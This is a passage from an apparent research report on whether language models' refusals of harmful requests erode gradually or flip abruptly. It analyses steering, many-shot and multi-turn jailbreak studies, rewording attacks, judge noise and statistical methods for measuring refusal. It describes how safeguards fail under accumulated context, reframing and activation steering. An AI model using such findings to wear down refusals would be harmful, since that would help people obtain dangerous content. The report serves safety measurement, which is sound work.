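- Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, gave a correlation of 0.98. It began to match the personas after only a few examples, so a larger model may take bigger steps on the same prompt.
- For traits that models already tend to display, such as openness, the correlation was 0.87.
- In a task that taught the model to swap the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative", the correlation was 0.96. This is the only test with more than two possible answers, and it needed many more examples.

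The formula also predicts a much faster end to the transition than the power law of Anil and colleagues does. In the earlier invented power-law example, reaching 90% took nearly 480 times as many shots as reaching 10%, whereas here it takes fewer than five times as many. Results on the persona questions support the faster curve, but Bigelow and colleagues chose those questions partly because they expected the models to be close to 100% by 128 examples. Responses to harmful requests might not follow the same pattern, and Claude 2.0's rate of harmful replies was still rising at the longest prompts that Anil and colleagues tested.

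The formula is also limited because it describes averages. Bigelow and colleagues say it fits averages better than it fits the raw data, and they compare this to crowds that reason well together even when individuals do not. Like the averaged power laws, the fits therefore do not show that the probability rises smoothly within a single prompt.

The formula can also be described without Bayesian language, as a logistic regression on steering strength and a power of the number of examples. A good fit supports the claim that these two contributions add up in log-odds, but it doesn't show whether the model has anything inside it that should be called a belief.

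Bigelow and colleagues plot their results on a grid of examples against steering strength, and call the line where the persona becomes the more likely answer a phase boundary. In the formula, the probability of that answer is 50% on the line and changes smoothly on both sides, so this is not a phase transition in the physicist's sense. As they point out, though, a small change in context or steering can alter behaviour dramatically near the line.

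### Where the straight line ends

In the steering term, equal amounts of steering add equal amounts to the log-odds, but this holds only over a limited range. Bigelow and colleagues found that the range extended to a strength of about 3 in either direction for the first three traits on Llama-3.1-8B, and 1.5 for the other two. Beyond that, the model's answers drifted towards 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples. With another small model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

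Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, used the same models and layers as Bigelow and colleagues and found much the same pattern. They measured the difference in log-probability between an answer that fits a trait and a matching answer that doesn't. The tests included the psychopathy questions and open-ended writing, on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The difference grew roughly linearly under weak steering, then levelled off as steering got stronger. Small changes to the model's weights produced similar curves. The models were most likely to produce a coherent, relevant answer with almost no steering, and less likely as steering got stronger. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong steering moves activations away from the region the model learned to use in training.

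At high steering strengths, a model may fail to answer because it has stopped working properly. If a classifier counts such replies as refusals, a curve of refusal against steering strength will overstate the effect of steering on refusal.

A theoretical result suggests that measuring refusal by its first word may be misleading. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed a simplified language model in which each concept is a separate group of tokens. As steering towards a concept increases, the total probability of its group follows an S-shaped curve, but most individual tokens in the group become more likely and then less likely. Only the tokens most closely tied to the concept keep becoming more likely. Experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions.

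If refusal behaves like such a concept, a reply could become less likely to start with "I" while refusal is still becoming more likely, because the model has become more likely to open its refusals another way.

### Steering curves for refusal itself

None of the persona experiments involved refusing a harmful request. The most direct evidence on refusal comes from studies that steer a model towards refusal and count how many prompts it refuses.

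Joad and colleagues did this with Gemma-2-9B on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The second and third columns show the effect of a direction computed from harmful requests. The last column shows the effect of a direction computed from incomplete requests, which a model declines because it lacks information.

| Steering strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused (incomplete-request direction) |
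|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 25% | 20% |
| 30 | 97% | 59% | 38% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% | 47% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 88% |

A researcher who tried only strengths of 10 and 60 would see refusal of harmless prompts switch from occasional to almost universal, but the refusal rate at 30 falls in between. Refusal of the same prompts rises more slowly with the incomplete-request direction, which would mean a smaller value of a in the formula.

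The formula also predicts that steering at a given strength adds equally to the log-odds for harmful and harmless prompts, so the gap between them should stay constant. The gap was about 4.0 at a strength of 10 and 3.1 at 30, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 prompts in each group. The rates at higher strengths are too close to 100% for a useful comparison.

Results on Llama-3-8B look more like a threshold. The model refused 26% of the harmless prompts without steering. Steering with the direction from harmful requests raised this to 31% at a strength of 1 and 100% at 2.5. In log-odds, refusal rose more than ten times as fast between strengths 1 and 2.5 as between 0 and 1.

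The choice of prompts could explain why the average refusal rate stays flat at first. Joad and colleagues built the harmless set from equal numbers of prompts that the model had refused and prompts that it had answered. Weak steering can barely raise the refusal rate of the first group, which is already near 100%, or of the second if it is still far from the crossover. In that case, the average stays flat until the second group starts to cross, even if the log-odds of refusal rise at a constant rate for every prompt.

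The unsteered rate is doubtful as well. It should be 50% because of how the set was built, and Joad and colleagues say that it is, but their table for Llama gives 26%. Comparisons between steered results are safer than comparisons with the unsteered rate.

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, report a similarly steep curve on Tülu-3-8B, an open model with public fine-tuning data. They built steering vectors from examples of refusal and compliance, including examples that the model had probably seen in training. They then tested them on XSTest, whose safe prompts sound dangerous but are harmless. With one of these vectors, the share of safe prompts refused rose as follows:

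| Steering strength | Safe prompts refused | Log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | −1.7 |
| +2 | 50% | 0 |
| +4 | 98% | 3.9 |
| +6 | 100% | too high to estimate |

The second step added more than twice as much to the log-odds as the first. Steering could still have a constant effect on the log-odds for each prompt, because the prompts differ in their refusal probability, as with Llama, and the average need not follow the same curve as any one of them. In their main steering experiments, Bodin and colleagues also added the vector at every token of the reply, so a slight early push towards refusal could grow as the model continued from its own words. Measuring refusal rates for individual prompts over repeated replies at each strength would help to separate these explanations.

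The effect of a given steering strength also depends on the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) steered models towards refusal on prompts they would otherwise accept. Refusals generally increased, with the largest effect in Llama, a moderate one in Qwen and a smaller one in Gemma.

These curves show that steadily increasing the steering strength can take refusal from rare to nearly certain over a narrow range. They are much weaker evidence about attacks, because the steering pushed the model towards refusal, while an attack has to move it away, and because the context did not accumulate. A full test of the formula on refusal would vary both the number of compliant examples and the steering strength, using harmful requests that the model initially declines.

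### Counting the evidence in a conversation

The N in the formula counts examples of the same kind, but the turns of a conversation can differ greatly. In some, the user asks for harmless background, while in others the model gives a partial answer or refuses. To apply the formula to an attack, a researcher would need to know how much evidence each turn contributes.

The derivation suggests that each refusal counts against compliance instead of for it, so if k of the N examples are refusals and the rest are compliant, the evidence for compliance becomes γN^(−α)(N − 2k). In the invented case, 30 compliant examples give a 37% chance of compliance, and adding six refusals lowers it to 12%. Bigelow and colleagues did not test this, because all the examples in their main experiments agreed with the persona.

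The direction of the effect matches Li, Zhang and colleagues' finding that inserted refusals lowered compliance. They also found effects of order, which the formula could explain only if it weighted each turn by its position and by what came before.

Such weights would make the account harder to test, because with enough freedom they could fit almost any sequence of replies. A researcher could keep the account testable by estimating the weights from one set of conversations, then using them to predict the crossover in new conversations with the turns in a different order.

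## What two-peaked refusal probabilities show

If a model is always either refusing or complying, as the threshold view holds, its refusal probability should be close to 1 at most turns and close to 0 at nearly all the others. A histogram of these probabilities over many turns would be bimodal, meaning that it has two peaks. The peaks would help show how quickly refusal gives way, but they are weak evidence for two internal states because a single smooth process can also produce them.

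### How to test for two peaks

A histogram of single replies, like the one per round in *ADVERSA*, has two peaks however the model works, because each reply either refuses or doesn't. A proper test has to resample every turn:

1. Save a conversation, including the model's replies, and stop it after each turn.
2. At each stop, add the same harmful request and draw many replies at one temperature.
3. Plot the share of refusals at every stop, over many conversations.
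4. Compare the plot with what sampling noise alone could produce.

The request has to stay the same because escalating conversations begin with harmless questions. A model answers those almost every time and refuses the first harmful request almost every time, so a histogram of refusal probabilities for the original turns would have two peaks even if context had no effect.

The earlier replies have to stay the same too. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine commercial models for unflattering opinions about institutions, such as which funeral provider is least honest. Each model received each of 60 questions ten times on its own and ten times after a more extreme version of the same request. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when the question came alone and 65.8% of the time after the extreme version. The second figure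 combines conversations with different histories. Opus 5 answered the milder question 42.3% of the time when it had fully refused the extreme version, and at least 97% of the time when it had not. Resampling whole conversations can therefore produce an intermediate probability that is wrong for every one of those histories.

No study found for this report resampled every turn of an attack. The closest is *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), which tested cybersecurity requests. In one experiment, it sampled three replies to each of 20 requests from five deployed models. The models complied 93.0% of the time with no earlier turns, 90.0% after earlier turns in which the assistant had accepted, and 74.3% after turns in which it had refused. The last figure could mean that most requests had about a 75% chance of compliance, or that the models always complied with three quarters of the requests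 and never with the rest. Three replies per request are too few to tell which, because a request with a 75% chance of compliance would produce three identical outcomes 44% of the time.

Suppose the true refusal probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, with no peaks. With n draws per turn, every count of refusals from 0 to n would be equally likely, so all the draws would agree in 2/(n + 1) of turns. That is half of turns with three draws, 18% with ten and 4% with 50. Only an excess over these shares would be evidence of two peaks.

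Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this noise by fitting a curve to the counts instead of treating each observed share as exact. They assume that the chance p of a successful attack varies between requests according to a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1)

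Given p, the number of successes in n attempts follows a binomial distribution. Fitting this distribution together with the distribution of p gives estimates of α and β, which describe how p varies across requests. In a simulation with 159 requests, 50 attempts per request gave estimates almost as good as 1,000 did.

The beta density has a peak at 0 if α is below 1 and a peak at 1 if β is below 1. Feng and colleagues report that common attacks often have α below 1 and β below 2, which guarantees a peak at 0 but not at 1. They also compare requests rather than turns, and each attempt samples a new attack and a new verdict as well as a new reply. The method would also work for turns, but a beta distribution cannot have a peak in the middle as well as at both ends, so looking for a middle group would require a more flexible curve.

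### How one bell curve gives two peaks

Even if a test found two peaks in the probabilities, the underlying log-odds could have only one. Many small influences on a model's log-odds of compliance could add up to a roughly normal distribution, so let the log-odds z be normally distributed over turns, with mean 0 and variance v. The probability of compliance is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and its distribution can be derived in four steps.

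1. A small step in z changes p by p(1 − p) times that step, which is tiny near 0 and 1. Many different log-odds therefore crowd into a narrow range of probabilities at each end. The density of p is the density of z divided by p(1 − p):

   f(p) ∝ e^(−z²/2v) / [p(1 − p)]

2. The slope of log f, with respect to z, is −z/v + (2p − 1). The term 2p − 1 equals tanh(z/2), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

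3. Peaks and dips occur where the slope is zero, which means where tanh(z/2) = z/v.

4. This always holds at z = 0. There the curve on the left has a slope of 1/2, its steepest, and the straight line on the right has a slope of 1/v. If v is 2 or less, they meet only at zero, and p has a single peak at 50%. If v is greater than 2, they meet again on each side, and 50% becomes a dip between two peaks.

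| Standard deviation of log-odds | Variance | Peaks in the chance of compliance | Turns between 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | One, at 50% | 97% |
| 2 | 4 | Two, at 2% and 98% | 73% |
| 3 | 9 | Two, at 0.01% and 99.99% | 54% |
| 5 | 25 | Two, even closer to 0% and 100% | 34% |
| 10 | 100 | Two, even closer to 0% and 100% | 17% |

A histogram can therefore have two peaks even when most turns fall in between. With a standard deviation of 2, it has two peaks, but nearly three quarters of the turns are between 10% and 90%. A study should report that share as well as the histogram's shape. If the bell curve is not centred at zero, a variance above 2 is still necessary for two peaks but may not be enough.

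Steady erosion also produces two peaks. Suppose the log-odds of compliance rise from −8 to +8 by 0.4 a turn, which counts as gradual under the definition used here. The conversation lasts 41 turns, and at 30 of them the chance of compliance is below 10% or above 90%, because the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds to probability is flat at both ends.

Temperature can also create peaks. If a reply depends on a choice between two opening tokens, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds between them and quadruples the variance of those log-odds. A variance of 1 at a temperature of 1 would become 4 at a temperature of 0.5, turning one peak into two with no change to the model. In Larsen's data, between 13% and 24% of requests, depending on the model, changed label over five draws at a temperature of 1, compared with between 5% and 12% at a temperature of 0.

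### Looking for peaks in the log-odds

The conversion from log-odds to probability creates these peaks, so two peaks in the log-odds themselves would be better evidence for two states. In the 41-turn conversation, the log-odds are evenly spread. If a model jumped between two states, its turns would form two groups, say around −5 and +5, with hardly any near zero. Groups closer together might not show up as two peaks, because two bell curves of equal size and width merge into one peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

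Counting replies isn't precise enough to show whether the log-odds of refusal really have two peaks. Twenty refusals in 20 draws correspond to infinite log-odds, and the usual remedy, adding half a reply to each count, puts them at −3.7. Turns with true values well below −3.7 would nearly always be recorded at exactly −3.7, and turns with true values well above +3.7 at exactly +3.7. The counting itself would then create two peaks in the plot.

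A researcher would have to read the log-odds from the model's output probabilities, for example with the list of refusal phrases that Lu and colleagues used. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) describes a riskier shortcut, asking the model whether it would comply with a request and reading the probabilities of the two answers. The paper warns that no one has validated this as a measure of the model's actual refusal probability.

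Two peaks in an internal signal, such as the refusal projection, would be even better evidence, as long as the request stays the same and the signal is measured just before the reply. Simhi and colleagues took their measurement at a different point.

### Why a reply is usually all or nothing

Individual replies tend to refuse outright or answer in full, but this can happen without two-peaked refusal probabilities. A model with a refusal probability of 50% can write a complete refusal half the time and a complete answer the other half.

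Part of the explanation is that refusals are short and nearly uniform. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, collected replies from two small open models to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 ordinary instructions. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to the harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's most common opening appeared in more than 20% of its replies to them. The most common opening appeared in only about 1% of replies to ordinary instructions.

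One experiment trained a model to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed, unrelated sentence. The model learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps, including for requests it had not seen. Safe replies written for each request did not converge on a single form. How uniform refusals are therefore seems to depend on the replies developers choose for training, and models trained on more varied replies might refuse less uniformly.

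A uniform opening matters because a language model usually writes from left to right, choosing each word based on the ones before it. After "I cannot provide information", few likely continuations lead to a full answer. *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models* (Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues, 2026) compares this with diffusion models, which start from a fully masked text and fill it in over many steps. Harmful content in a draft can therefore disappear before the reply is finished. In three diffusion models, 63% to 73% of the replies that were harmful at some intermediate step ended up harmless. A left-to-right model cannot delete what it has written, although it can still stop or change course.

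Two of these diffusion models can also write from left to right, so Rahimi and colleagues could change the sampling method without changing the weights. Refusal rates under five kinds of attack were 0 to 55 percentage points higher with the diffusion method. How a model turns its probabilities into text can therefore greatly affect refusal. The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary chat models, since these two were built for diffusion and left-to-right writing may not suit them.

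Kwon (2026) tested more directly when a reply becomes committed, in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, under an attack that reduced its refusal rate from 100% to 3%. Kwon copied activations from the model's own refusals into its replies to requests that had not been used to produce those activations. This raised the refusal rate to 74%, and copying them into only the first half of the reply worked as well as copying them throughout.

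A second intervention added a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It was weaker but showed the timing more clearly:

| Where the harm direction was added | Replies that refused |
|---|---|
| Whole reply | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| First position only | 9% |

The opening therefore commits the model to refusing or complying in the rest of the reply, but this takes more than one token. "Half" is very little text here, because the stretch Kwon tested included only 18 tokens written by the model. A model without safety training depended on early text in a similar way, which suggests that the dependence comes mostly from ordinary next-word prediction rather than a special refusal mechanism.

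Early commitment also gives a reason to doubt that the model is in one of two states before it starts to write. The same input text produces the same activations just before the reply, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. When 20 replies sampled from that text include both refusals and full answers, those activations cannot have fixed the outcome. The split must happen during the reply, as randomly chosen early tokens lead to a refusal or a full answer.

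Kwon's results also hint at a graded signal behind the all-or-nothing replies. Under a weaker form of the attack, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with 29. A probe scored how harmful each request was, based on the model's activations. When a refused request was paired with one the model complied with, the refused request had the higher score in 63% to 72% of pairs, depending on the layer. This is only moderate evidence because there were so few requests, but it is what we would expect if a stronger harm signal made refusal more likely without guaranteeing it.

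Models don't always commit to refusing or answering in their opening words. Jordan found that GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. Over 7,664 test prompts, a search for refusal openings put its refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with 20.9% when two judge models read the replies. The search undercounted refusals by Opus 5, at 7.0% compared with 11.5%, because Opus 5 opens its refusals conversationally. Any histogram based on opening words would misplace both models.

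### The unstable band

The main evidence against a clean split between refused and granted requests is that models sometimes refuse and sometimes grant the same request. In *RAW* (2026), a study of real conversations, one user sent an identical yes-or-no question twice in a month and got one refusal and one answer. *Furina*, presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, describes an "instability region" in which small changes to an input make refusal random.

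Larsen's repeated draws give an idea of how wide this band is for harmful requests without added context. On Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of the 876 requests received the same label in all 20 draws. Another 18% changed label occasionally, and the remaining 14% had no label that appeared in at least 16 draws. A plot of stability against compliance shows a dense cluster of consistent refusals and a loose scatter of requests whose labels varied, but no comparable cluster of consistent compliance.

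Some of the variable requests succeed often. At least one reply complied in 454 combinations of request and model. The compliance rate was about 50% or more in half of these combinations and below 20% in 31% of them. However, Larsen mixes temperatures, so a request that always succeeds at one temperature and always fails at another can look like an intermediate case.

More recent commercial models also have such a band of prompts, which they sometimes refuse and sometimes answer. Jordan took prompts that a model had refused once, leaving out the benchmarks' harmful sets, and submitted each one four more times. Depending on the model, between 1.9% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 15.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of these prompts produced both refusals and answers. Four draws will miss many unstable prompts, since a prompt with a 10% chance of compliance is refused all four times in 66% of cases. The results depend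 even more on how the study treats disagreements between its judges. Under the loosest rule, the range was 21.8% to 34.5%, and Jordan advises reading the figures only as orders of magnitude.

Sampling noise can also make compliance rates in the middle band look closer to 50% than they are. The prompts that Jordan selected for their mixed results had a compliance rate of 42.3% in the draws used to select them, but 23.1% on a fresh draw. Many of these prompts were apparently closer to consistent refusal than the four selection draws suggested.

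*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) tested whether refusals hold when requests are reworded. The study took 65 malware-related requests that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused, and tried 25 variants of each. Both models refused more than 94% of the variants, but at least one variant obtained full or partial compliance for 27.7% of the original requests on GPT-4o and 31.8% on GPT-4.1.

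These refusal failures were concentrated in a minority of requests. If every request had shared the average failure rate, refusal would have failed at least once for about 67% of requests on GPT-4o and 74% on GPT-4.1. The requests for which refusal did fail got past it on about 4 of their 25 variants on average, so the models refused even these requests most of the time. The type of content mattered more than the style of wording. Refusal failed in 16% of runs requesting ransomware text on GPT-4o and 24% on GPT-4.1, but it never failed for requests for malware code.

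Heverin's figures are hard to interpret as refusal probabilities because each variant received only one reply, so a failure may reflect the new wording or just chance. Some variants also asked for less detail or a more abstract description, which changes what the model would be providing. Jordan found that this makes a large difference. Of 265 requests for usable content that were answered only some of the time, 263 were always answered when rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic.

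Noise in the judge can widen the band too. In Monteuuis, Chen and Petit's *The Great Pretender* (2026), repeated scoring changed nothing when the judge's temperature was 0. At a temperature of 1, the share of attacks that the judge labelled harmful all ten times was 15 to 54 percentage points lower. Larsen's judge gave inconsistent labels within 9 of 154 sets of five identical replies for Qwen 2.5 and 1 of 643 for Llama. When Larsen kept only replies on which two judges agreed, the share of requests with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, so judge noise probably explains some of the instability but not most.

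The band of intermediate refusal probabilities rules out the strictest threshold claim, that no text leaves a model between refusal and compliance. It fits the gradual view, which predicts intermediate probabilities near the crossover point, but it also fits a steep transition with most requests well to one side. None of these studies followed a conversation turn by turn, so they can't show whether the refusal probability moves through the band gradually or jumps past it in a single step as context accumulates.

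### Partial compliance as a middle state

A reply can also be intermediate, giving only part of what the user asked for. This is separate from an intermediate refusal probability, and a request can have both. In Larsen's data, one request for harmful instructions produced 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. Its refusal probability was about 15%, but its chance of full compliance was only 40%, so a refusal probability near 0 doesn't mean that full compliance is nearly certain.

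The rate of partial compliance varies between studies. On Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen's first judge labelled 10.9% of replies partial and 5.9% compliant. Heverin, who labelled replies by hand, found fewer partial answers than full ones, with 0.98% partial and 3.38% full on GPT-4o, and 1.70% partial and 3.58% full on GPT-4.1. The two studies used different models, requests and definitions of partial compliance. Larsen's judges looked for limited information with warnings, whereas Heverin counted refusals that included meaningful information about the requested item.

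The middle label is also unreliable. In Larsen's comparison of two judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 3,954 replies "partial". The other judge agreed on fewer than half of them (1,842), labelling 1,580 as refusals and 532 as full compliance. If a histogram shows a small middle group, much of that group's size could depend on the choice of judge.

If refusal erodes along a single scale, partial answers should become more common as a conversation approaches the crossover point and less common after it. In an invented example, a reply is partial when a graded quantity falls between two cut-offs, set so that 46% of replies are partial at the crossover. Four log-odds units to either side, only 4% would be. If the model instead switched directly between refusing and complying, partial answers would stay rare throughout. To compare these predictions, a study would have to sample replies repeatedly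 at each turn and record refusals, partial answers and full compliance separately.

*MUSE* (2026), a platform for testing safety over several turns, classifies replies as direct refusal, indirect refusal, partial compliance, full compliance or unresponsive. Its published distribution counts each conversation only under the most compliant label it reached, so a conversation with five partial answers before full compliance is counted the same way as one that went straight from refusal to full compliance.

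Partial answers can also be safe, as when a model declines to give instructions but explains the general topic or offers to help with something else. In Jordan's main experiment, 90.1% of Opus 5's refusals of extreme requests ended with an offer to help with something else, compared with 66.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Jordan's judges counted a different task as a refusal and a narrower version of the requested task as partial, but neither label shows whether the content was harmful.

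When a model moves from a bare refusal to a harmless explanation, a judge may raise its score from 1 to 2 or 3. This can look like erosion, although the model may be no more likely to give the harmful content. Separating safe partial answers from harmful ones would show whether the middle of the scale is a step towards compliance or a stable way of declining.

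## How averages and scoring cut-offs change the apparent shape

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, each in a separate ten-turn conversation. In each conversation it is certain to refuse before a particular turn and certain to comply from then on, and ten conversations switch at each turn. The average compliance rate then rises in a straight line from 10% at turn 1 to 100% at turn 10, even though the probability of compliance in any one conversation is always either 0 or 1.

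Another 100 requests could produce the same line if refusal eroded at the same rate for all of them, with each having a 10% chance of compliance at turn 1, a 20% chance at turn 2 and so on. A researcher could tell the two sets apart by sampling two replies to every request at turn 5. The two replies would always agree if each request has a threshold, but only half the time if refusal erodes. With one reply per request, the two sets look the same however many requests the study includes.

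### What averages hide

Averaging can also hide sudden changes during training. A model's loss (its average prediction error) usually falls smoothly, but Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that this smooth curve is the sum of many sudden drops at different times. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples by the shape of their individual loss curves. The groups matched the positions of the digits. When they split each example's curve further, by the direction in which the model's weights were moving, they also found groups for carrying a digit, which the undivided curves had not revealed. By analogy, even a smooth curve for a single harmful request could combine several small switches.

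Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of copies of small models on addition, varying only the random seed, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many model sizes, the copies split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. As the models grew, the most common score jumped at a particular size, but the average score and the share of copies above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. Similarly, a model could abandon refusal suddenly within a conversation while the probability of it doing so changes slowly.

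Averaging can also make gradual change look sudden. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted benchmark questions by difficulty and compared models of increasing size. At first, performance on the easy and hard questions moved in opposite directions, so the average stayed flat. The average rose sharply once both were improving. The average compliance rate in a set of conversations would do the same if early turns made the model more likely to refuse some requests and less likely to refuse others.

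An average can also stay flat while the results for individual prompts change. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled replies to 100 harmful prompts at a range of temperatures. The average success rate hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts spread over many more values.

### What a cut-off adds

Suppose a judge scores successive replies in one conversation 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a success requires at least a 4, as in *ADVERSA* and the survey by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, the record becomes three failures followed by two successes and no longer shows the steady climb. Li, Zhang and colleagues use a cut-off of 5, which would move the first success one turn later.

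A scoring cut-off is useful because it can mark a difference that matters for harm. In the *ADVERSA* rubric, a 3 means general content that nobody could act on, and a 4 means specific content that is mostly usable. But the boundary between them does not have to match any boundary inside the model.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, describes how a score can change smoothly while the share of results above a fixed cut-off changes sharply. How sharply depends on how much the scores vary. The table shows an invented case in which the scores are normally distributed and the cut-off is 4.

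| Average score | Successes if the standard deviation is 0.4 | Successes if it is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.01% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 16% |
| 3.5 | 11% | 31% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5 | 89% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 84% |

Pooling different requests increases the variation, so averaging counteracts the sudden jumps that the cut-off creates. For the same replies, scores could therefore climb evenly and successes appear suddenly within each conversation, while the success rate over the whole set rises smoothly.

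Many studies also count a request as a success if any reply so far has reached the cut-off, so the success rate cannot fall as turns are added. With the constant 20% hazard from the earlier example, the rate over five turns is 20%, 36%, 49%, 59% and 67%. This looks like erosion, although the model's chance of refusing never changes.

Repeating the analysis with different cut-offs can show whether a result depends on the one chosen. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which trains models that handle images and text to stay safe over several turns, scores replies from −3 to 3 and counts the first score below 2 as the failure. The trained models lasted longer than the originals before failing, and this held at other cut-offs. That supports the comparison between models, but it doesn't show whether scores fell gradually or abruptly in any one conversation.

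### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about cut-offs concerns emergent abilities, skills that seem to be absent in small language models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the suddenness comes mainly from the researcher's choice of metric. Their explanation has three steps:

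1. As a model grows, its chance p of getting any one token right rises smoothly.
2. The researcher gives credit only if all L tokens of the answer are right. If the tokens are independent, which is only roughly true, the chance of that is p^L.
3. For an answer of 20 tokens, raising p from 80% to 90% and then to 99% raises the success rate from 1% to 12% and then to 82%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the GPT-3 family on arithmetic. Accuracy rose sharply with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. More test questions showed that even the small models were above chance. The researchers also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that over 92% relied on two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability.

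In a refusal study, a judge that gives a 5 only when a reply contains every necessary part will record a jump even if each part becomes gradually more likely. A study with 100 requests and one reply to each can't measure a compliance rate below 1%, so a slow early rise below that level will look flat.

Several replies accept part of the argument. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a smoother metric may measure something else. A model can assign a higher probability to the correct option without getting better at telling it from the wrong ones, and the Brier score, a squared error on the probabilities, can improve just because the model divides probability differently among the wrong options. The same objection applies to the log-probability of a prepared harmful answer, which the many-shot studies used.

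Zhao and colleagues found that some jumps remain under continuous metrics. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset the last layers of each to random values, and retrained them on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When a tenth of the data was multiple-choice, the copies formed two groups in accuracy, and also in log-likelihood, which has no cut-off. The low group had failed to learn only the answer format, a modest skill, but the gap between the groups was real. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

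The raw scores in *ADVERSA* suggest that its four successes were not artifacts of the scoring cut-off. Three received a 5 from all three judges in the first round, and the fourth rose from a 1 to a 4 in one round. But each score describes a single sampled reply, and the attacker had changed the wording, so even this jump is weak evidence of how the refusal probability moved.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this debate, discusses whether an ability still counts as emergent if it appears suddenly under a pass-or-fail metric but grows continuously under a finer one. For refusal, the answer depends on the purpose of the measurement. The pass-or-fail cut-off is needed to identify when a user first receives usable harmful content, but warning of that moment in advance requires the finer scale.

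### Selection among the survivors

Averages over turns can also mislead because the set of conversations changes. The requests a model is most willing to grant succeed early and drop out, so later turns contain mostly harder ones. The hazard, which is the share of remaining conversations where the model gives in at each turn, then falls even if the model's chance of refusing any particular request stays the same from turn to turn.

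In the following invented case, 50 requests have a 50% chance of success at each turn and 50 have a 2% chance.

| Turn | Easier requests left | Harder requests left | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 26% |
| 2 | 25 | 49 | 18% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 48 | 12% |
| 5 | 3.1 | 46 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 42 | 2% |

Selection could have produced the falling hazard in *ADVERSA*, but it is a poor explanation for the low scores at which the 11 unsuccessful conversations settled, because the same 11 conversations continued from the first round to the tenth. The paper interprets those low scores as models consolidating their refusals.

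Selection could also explain why cumulative drift seemed to protect models in the study by Li, Krishnan and Padman, who suggest that models adapt. Suppose two conversations have both survived to turn 5, one with large changes between messages and one with small changes. Large changes raised the hazard, so the first conversation has survived a harder test and is more likely to involve a question on which the model is hard to sway. Its later hazard would be lower even if the model had not adapted at all. Comparing conversations at the same turn doesn't remove this effect, and adjusting for question difficulty removes only part of it.

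### How exponentials add up to a power law

Repeated sampling isolates the effect of selection. A researcher makes many varied attempts at each harmful request, each in a fresh conversation, so no context builds up. If each attempt at a request has a chance p of success, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially with k. But studies of several models found that −log of the average success rate falls much more slowly, as a power law a·k^(−b).

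Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show that the power law comes from the spread of p across requests. Once most requests have succeeded, −log of the average success rate is nearly equal to the share that have not. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The share of requests that have not succeeded after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k. For small p, this is close to e^(−kp).
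2. After many attempts, only requests with very small p are left. Suppose their density near zero is C·p^(b−1).
3. The remaining share is then the integral of C·p^(b−1)·e^(−kp), which equals C·Γ(b)·k^(−b). The gamma function Γ(b) is just a constant once b is fixed.

The result is a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, an exact power law in the aggregate requires this pattern near zero.

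The simplest example has p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share left after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1).

| Attempts | Chance that all fail if p = 10% | Chance that all fail if p = 1% | Share of all requests left |
|---|---|---|---|
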